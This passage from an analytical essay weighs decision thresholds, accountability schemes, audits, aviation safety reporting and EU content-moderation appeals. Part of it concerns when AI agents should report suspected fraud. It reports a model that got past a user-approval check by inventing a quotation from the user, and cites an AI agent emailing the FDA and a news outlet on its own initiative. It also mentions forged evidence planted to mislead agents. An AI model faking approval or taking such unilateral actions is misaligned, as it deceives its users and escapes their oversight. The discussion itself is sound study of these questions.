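The first reason for a high threshold is that an agent sees little of the situation. An agent that has read one folder may mistake a memo about deleting trial data for evidence of a cover-up, when the company's lawyers have already told the regulator about it. An employee could ask a colleague or wait a week, but an agent may have only the files and the current conversation. Its d′ is therefore lower than its skill at reading documents would suggest.

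People can also deceive an agent. Someone who wants to harm a competitor could plant forged emails where the competitor's agent will read them. Models are not good at resisting such deception. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. If agents reported fraud on weak evidence, people would have more reason to forge it, and a smaller share of the agents' reports would be true.

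Another premise is that copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. Suppose that 10,000 companies receive the same confusing but innocent document. If each has a human assistant with an independent 1% chance of misreading it as proof of fraud, about 100 assistants will send a mistaken report. If the assistants are instead identical copies of one model with a 1% chance of misreading it, either all 10,000 will report fraud or none will.

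The expected number of mistaken reports is 100 in both cases, so copying matters only if the harm grows faster than the number of reports. This might happen if a regulator could handle 100 false reports but would lose track of real ones among 10,000. If the harm grows with the square of the number of reports, the expected harm is about 99 times as large with the copies. The constitution makes a similar general point about copies. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to refusals in the Model Spec's section on intellectual freedom, since avoiding a topic in every conversation could shut some viewpoints out of public life.

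Misses are correlated too. A model that overlooks one type of fraud will tend to overlook it at every company, while among 10,000 human assistants, some would probably notice it. Shared errors are easier to fix, though, because a developer can correct every copy at once. Real copies behave less uniformly than those in this example, since they see different files and small changes in wording can change their answers.

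The last premise is that some actions are irreversible. Nobody can recall an accusation emailed to a journalist, whereas a user can quickly correct an agent that has misunderstood a memo. But a miss may also cause irreversible harm. If the drug company had been real, patients could have died. Irreversibility is a reason to wait only if somebody can use the time to check and little damage occurs meanwhile, as with the network security alerts.

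As with the agent that isolates computers, these premises support a separate threshold for each action. If mistakenly raising a concern with the user does a thousandth of the harm that a timely warning would prevent, the agent should speak up when the probability that the concern is justified reaches about 0.1%. If a false accusation to a regulator does as much harm as a true one would prevent, the agent should be at least 50% sure before making one. However, OpenAI notes that asking users to confirm trivial steps could train them to approve everything.

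### Harm that the agent could have prevented

A complete ban on reporting goes further than these premises justify. It would apply even if an agent had watched executives destroy records of patients' deaths and its user had told it to keep quiet. Raising the concern with that user would prevent nothing and might warn the culprit. In the threshold formula, the ban is equivalent to making a mistaken report infinitely bad. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whistleblowing and the machine* that no set of precise rules can cover every situation, and that agents should therefore be able to break confidentiality to expose wrongdoing.

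Defenders of a ban can reply that a competent forger would also supply overwhelming evidence. They can also doubt the agent's own account, since the agent might invent evidence. In Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, the model once got past a check that required the user's approval by supplying a quotation the user had never written. Such cases were very rare, and the model was trying to finish a task rather than report a crime.

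The ban also suits the companies that impose it. A developer whose model wrongly accuses a customer may lose that customer and face a lawsuit, while few people would blame the developer if the model read about a fraud and ignored it. Slavkovik and colleagues add that companies have little wish to build agents that could expose the companies' own conduct. These incentives are a reason to ask for better evidence than the companies' word that models cannot yet be trusted to report anything, though they do not refute the argument for caution.

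A less drastic option is to give agents somewhere to report concerns. Slavkovik and colleagues propose authorised channels to the company's compliance staff, an independent auditor and a regulator. An agent would normally start with compliance staff and go to the auditor or regulator if the matter was urgent or the first report failed. Someone would check each report for contradictions with reliable evidence before opening an investigation. A false positive would then take up some staff time instead of leading to a public accusation, although forged evidence could still pass the first check if it was consistent with the reliable evidence.

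They would limit this scheme to wrongdoing by the company that makes or deploys the agent, and favour very strong privacy protection for people at home. Under these rules, Claude Opus 4's email to the FDA might have qualified as an urgent report if that channel had been authorised, but the copy to the news organisation would not have.

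## Ways to make both errors count

A reporting channel gives a company a way to handle an AI agent's suspicions, but the agent's developer still loses little if the agent stays silent. To correct such an imbalance, an organisation can change how visible each error is or how severely it punishes each one. It can also take the choice of threshold away from the person who fears the punishment.

### Judging how someone decided

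An inquiry can hold an operator responsible for the result of a decision (outcome accountability) or for how the operator made it (process accountability). Under process accountability, a captain who makes the required checks and weighs the evidence sensibly faces no penalty, even if he lets an attacker through or fires on an airliner. Because he expects no penalty for either error, only his concern about the harm determines his threshold, and in the sanction model that concern is enough to set it correctly.

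*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on when accountability reduces bias and when it increases it. The experiments tended to favour process accountability, according to *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014). People who expected to explain their reasoning were less likely to keep putting money into a failing investment, searched for information more thoroughly, and gave probabilities that matched events more closely. But Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that "only quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" make people more self-critical.

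In most of these experiments, participants did not know which procedure their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually do know, and Patil and colleagues argue that their safest course is then to follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, warn that process accountability can "ossify into bureaucratic rituals", with staff spending their effort on looking rigorous. Their warning is mostly an argument from how organisations tend to behave, though it is easy to believe of a security team that fills in a form for every alert. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, comes closer to testing it. In a simulated meeting, advertising professionals who had to answer for their decisions sometimes favoured information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to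 over the most accurate information.

Outcome accountability did better in later research. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament in which 1,850 people forecast political events. Forecasters were randomly assigned to answer for their accuracy (outcome accountability), their reasoning (process accountability) or both. Half of the score for reasoning came from other forecasters' ratings and half from measures of activity, such as how many links a forecaster included. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. But process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew, which improved the forecasts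 of those who read their explanations.

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments and found no overall difference in performance between process and outcome accountability. Process accountability worked better on simple tasks and outcome accountability on complex ones, but results varied widely within each group. The split also depends on debatable labels, since the raters classed judging job interviews as simple.

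A warship's captain may have to decide how to respond to an attack only once in a career, while the forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and learn from the results. One result is weak evidence of whether he chose well. For rare threats, an inquiry therefore has little choice but to judge the process, perhaps along with results from exercises, even though the complexity of the crew's task might seem to favour judging them by results.

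The process can also favor one choice. If a court requires a page of explanation for each release but none for a detention, a judge who follows the procedure still has a reason to detain. Process accountability removes the imbalance only if acting and not acting require similar justification.

### Checking a random sample of dismissed alarms

A company can find more of its misses by examining some of the cases in which it did nothing. In the earlier example of 10,000 alarms, security software at the best threshold isolates 965 computers, 75 of which have real intruders. It dismisses the other 9,035 alarms, including 25 caused by real intruders that the company doesn't know about.

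Suppose the company picks a tenth of the dismissed alarms at random, investigates them thoroughly and finds two intrusions. It multiplies by ten to estimate 20 misses in total. Adding the 75 intrusions it caught gives 95, so it estimates its miss rate at 20/95, or 21%, while the true rate is 25%.

That estimate is close partly by luck. Finding two intrusions in a tenth of the alarms is consistent with anything from about 3 to 70 misses overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. The audit could therefore barely distinguish the best threshold from the one that let 69 intrusions through, set by the manager who feared complaints about laptops. The audit would also have a 7% chance of finding nothing. Even at 15 minutes a check, it would take about 225 hours.

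Rarer threats require larger audit samples. For a 95% chance of finding at least one miss, the number of dismissed cases an auditor must check is roughly three divided by the share of them that are misses. In the company's case, one dismissed alarm in 361 is real, so the auditor needs to check about 1,100. In the earlier calculation for ChatGPT, the automated system overlooks 18 future attackers among 900 million users, or one in 50 million. An auditor would have to read the conversations of about 150 million people to be fairly sure of including one attacker, and might not recognise him. It is more practical to audit only the accounts that the system flagged but reviewers did not refer. About one in 6,200 of those belongs to a future attacker, so a sample of 19,000 would be enough, but the auditor would learn nothing about the attackers whom the system never flagged.

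An auditor can find more misses by concentrating on cases just below the threshold. If the company checks half of the 1,000 highest-scoring dismissed alarms and a twentieth of the rest, it does about 900 checks, as before, but finds seven misses on average instead of two or three. Its estimate of the total number of misses is no more precise, because each miss found among the lower-scoring alarms now counts as 20 in the estimate. The extra checks are more useful for testing whether the threshold is set correctly. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false positive, alarms just below the threshold should be real slightly less than one time in 51, so if one in ten turns out to be real, the threshold is too high.

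Testers can also get around the rarity of real threats by planting fake ones. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of baggage. With 300 planted threats, a tester can measure a miss rate of 25% to within about 5 percentage points, however rare real threats are. The measured rate applies to real threats only if the planted ones resemble them, and real attackers may use methods the tester did not think of.

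Audits are a poor basis for punishment. The laptop manager expected a sanction of 0.9 for each false positive, so matching a cost ratio of 50 requires an expected sanction of 45 for each miss. If an audit reveals only a tenth of misses, the sanction for each discovered miss must be 450, nine times the harsh penalty in the earlier example. The company would do better to stop punishing false positives and use the audit to correct the threshold.

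The equivalent audit in a bail court would mean releasing some detained defendants at random, and some of them would commit crimes that detention would have prevented.

### Reports that pilots can make safely

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low a controller's clearance allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same area and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

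The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this accident. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, pays for the system. The space agency NASA has run it since 1976 and has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before it shares a report and returns the identifying part of the form to the sender as proof of filing.

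If the FAA discovers the violation in another way, it may still record it against the pilot. But it waives the fine or licence suspension under four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot responsible for another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when he learned or should have learned of it.

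The FAA may not use the report itself to punish the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Despite the waiver, employers can discipline a pilot under their own rules.

The system lowers the sanction. It also lets other people learn about an error without being able to trace it to whoever made it, whereas visibility normally reveals both. Pilots and others file tens of thousands of reports a year, so many evidently trust the system. It is much harder to establish whether it has prevented accidents, since training, radar and cockpit warnings improved over the same decades. The survey of defensive decisions among German managers gives the idea some indirect support.

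The greatest limitation of protected reporting in threat response is that people can report only the mistakes they know about. An analyst who wrongly dismissed an alert can't report the error until somebody finds the intruder. Protected reporting therefore works best for errors that were obvious to the person involved but did no lasting harm. A naval version could have covered the 1988 incident in which a warship turned a British Airways flight into the path of another aircraft, but under the FAA's terms it would not have covered the shootdown of Flight 655.

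The number of reports is also a poor measure of how often an error occurs. Pilots benefit most from the waiver when they expect the FAA to find out anyway, so the reports probably over-represent errors that a controller saw on radar.

### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Until recently, users often had no effective way to complain when a social media platform removed their harmless posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes these false positives more visible. The European Commission's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on digital platforms* explains that platforms must give users clear and specific reasons for removing content or restricting an account, and that a public database collects those reasons. Users can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body or a court. They can also challenge a platform's decision to leave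 up a post they reported, so the procedure covers misses too.

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside bodies review far fewer cases. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives results from April 2025 to March 2026 for cases where the centre could review the content.

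| What the user challenged | Decisions after review | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving up a reported post | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

These rates can be much higher than the share of all removals that are mistakes, because wronged users are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 5% of them by mistake. If 20% of the wronged users appeal, along with 2% of the users who broke the rules, the platform receives 10,000 justified appeals and 19,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 34% of the appealed removals, almost seven times the true error rate, and 40,000 mistakes would go uncorrected.

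If the platform then makes appealing easier, the reversal rate may fall even though the quality of its decisions hasn't changed. If 25% of wronged users and 5% of rule-breakers appeal, the rate drops to 21%, although the platform corrects 2,500 more mistakes. A regulator who used the reversal rate to measure accuracy would conclude that moderation had improved.

Campaign groups make the cases about posts left online even less typical, because groups that want to prove a pattern have good reason to choose clear examples. Three groups concerned with hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and it decided 68% in their favour. Another organisation submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments posted around a single football match.

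Missing evidence distorts the totals too. In 72% of all its decisions, Appeals Centre Europe decided for the user by default because the platform never sent it the content. Counting these as reversals raises its overall rate from 59% to 88%. A similar difficulty affects the 84% figure from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of the system's value. Some of them work for User Rights, and the others work for a company that sells moderation and compliance services.

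Winning an appeal often changes nothing because the decisions do not bind the platforms. Eder and colleagues report that the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The appeals therefore do more to make errors visible than to penalize them.

All eleven certified dispute bodies are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. They argue that this rewards the bodies for handling many cases instead of deciding them well. The fee is also a weaker sanction, because a platform pays for defending a correct decision as well as a mistaken one. Charging platforms only when they lose would target errors better, but would give the bodies a financial reason to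 side with users.

On 30 November 2026, the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to make it simpler to report illegal content and to challenge its decisions. The reporting tool must be reachable within two clicks instead of the previous 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), which makes misses easier to report. Ströbele Romero points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026) that unjustified account suspensions remain an unsolved problem. If reporting becomes much easier while suspended users still struggle to get a proper review, Meta will have more reason to remove doubtful posts and accounts.

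An appeal works best when the action can be reversed and the person it targets knows who took it. If an AI company reports someone to the police, that person may never learn why officers came to the door.

### A cost ratio set in advance

All of these remedies leave the operator to decide how much worse a miss is than a false positive. A named authority, such as a minister, a regulator or a company's board, could decide this instead. For each kind of action, it would state in writing how many false positives it would accept to prevent one miss. The operator would then estimate the probability of a threat and act if it exceeded the threshold set by that ratio. If a properly made decision turned out badly, the authority would answer for the ratio, and the operator would only have to show that they had followed it.

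This sets the threshold directly and moves the sanction to the person who chose it. Tetlock and Mellers recommend something similar for intelligence agencies. They describe three analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are building nuclear weapons but make different errors because each has a different idea of what the agency will tolerate. Managers should therefore tell analysts how they weigh the two errors. For example, they could say that they will accept dozens of false alarms to avoid missing one rare disaster, but that for common events they regard a false alarm and a miss as equally bad.

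Some financial firms judge traders by whether they kept to limits on how much risk they may take with the firm's money. A trader who exceeds those limits can lose his job even if he made a large profit.

The closest evidence for threat response is Albright's study of bail judges. The judges may have risked more misses because an official recommendation let them share the blame. Kentucky's judges later followed the recommendations less often, so an authority also has to check whether operators follow the ratio it sets.

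Auditing the weakest cases in which an operator acted can show how the operator weighs misses against false alarms. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, about one in 51 of those cases should be a real threat. If one in ten is real, the operator is acting as if a miss were only nine times as bad.

A fixed ratio can also stop people from counting the harm of a miss twice. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is 1% likely but reports 5% because a miss would be terrible. A commander who treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm acts at about 2%, so he acts on the report when he should have held back. If the ratio is on record, the analyst has less reason to exaggerate, because he can see that the commander's threshold already accounts for how bad a miss is.

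The authority needs separate ratios for airliners and fighters, or for laptops and payment servers. But it does not need to change them when attacks become more common, because the operator's probability estimate already accounts for that. A published ratio might help an attacker stay just below the threshold, so armed forces may have to show theirs only to a minister or a parliamentary committee.

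The main weakness is that the authority has its own incentives. A minister who expects the press to report misses but not false alarms will set the ratio too high, and operators will then apply it in every case. Audits and appeals can help by exposing false alarms to the minister's critics. Many authorities will also prefer not to state a ratio, since doing so amounts to admitting how many innocent people they are prepared to harm. For example, the published passages of the Navy's orders after the attack on the Stark do not specify how sure a captain had to be before he fired.

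Vague language can conceal an extreme ratio. Tetlock and Mellers mention that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Vice President Dick Cheney allegedly considered even a 1% chance of terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon too much. Acting at 1% implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive. If the government had stated that ratio, Congress could have asked whether failing to stop such a weapon would be 99 times as bad as invading a country that posed no such threat.
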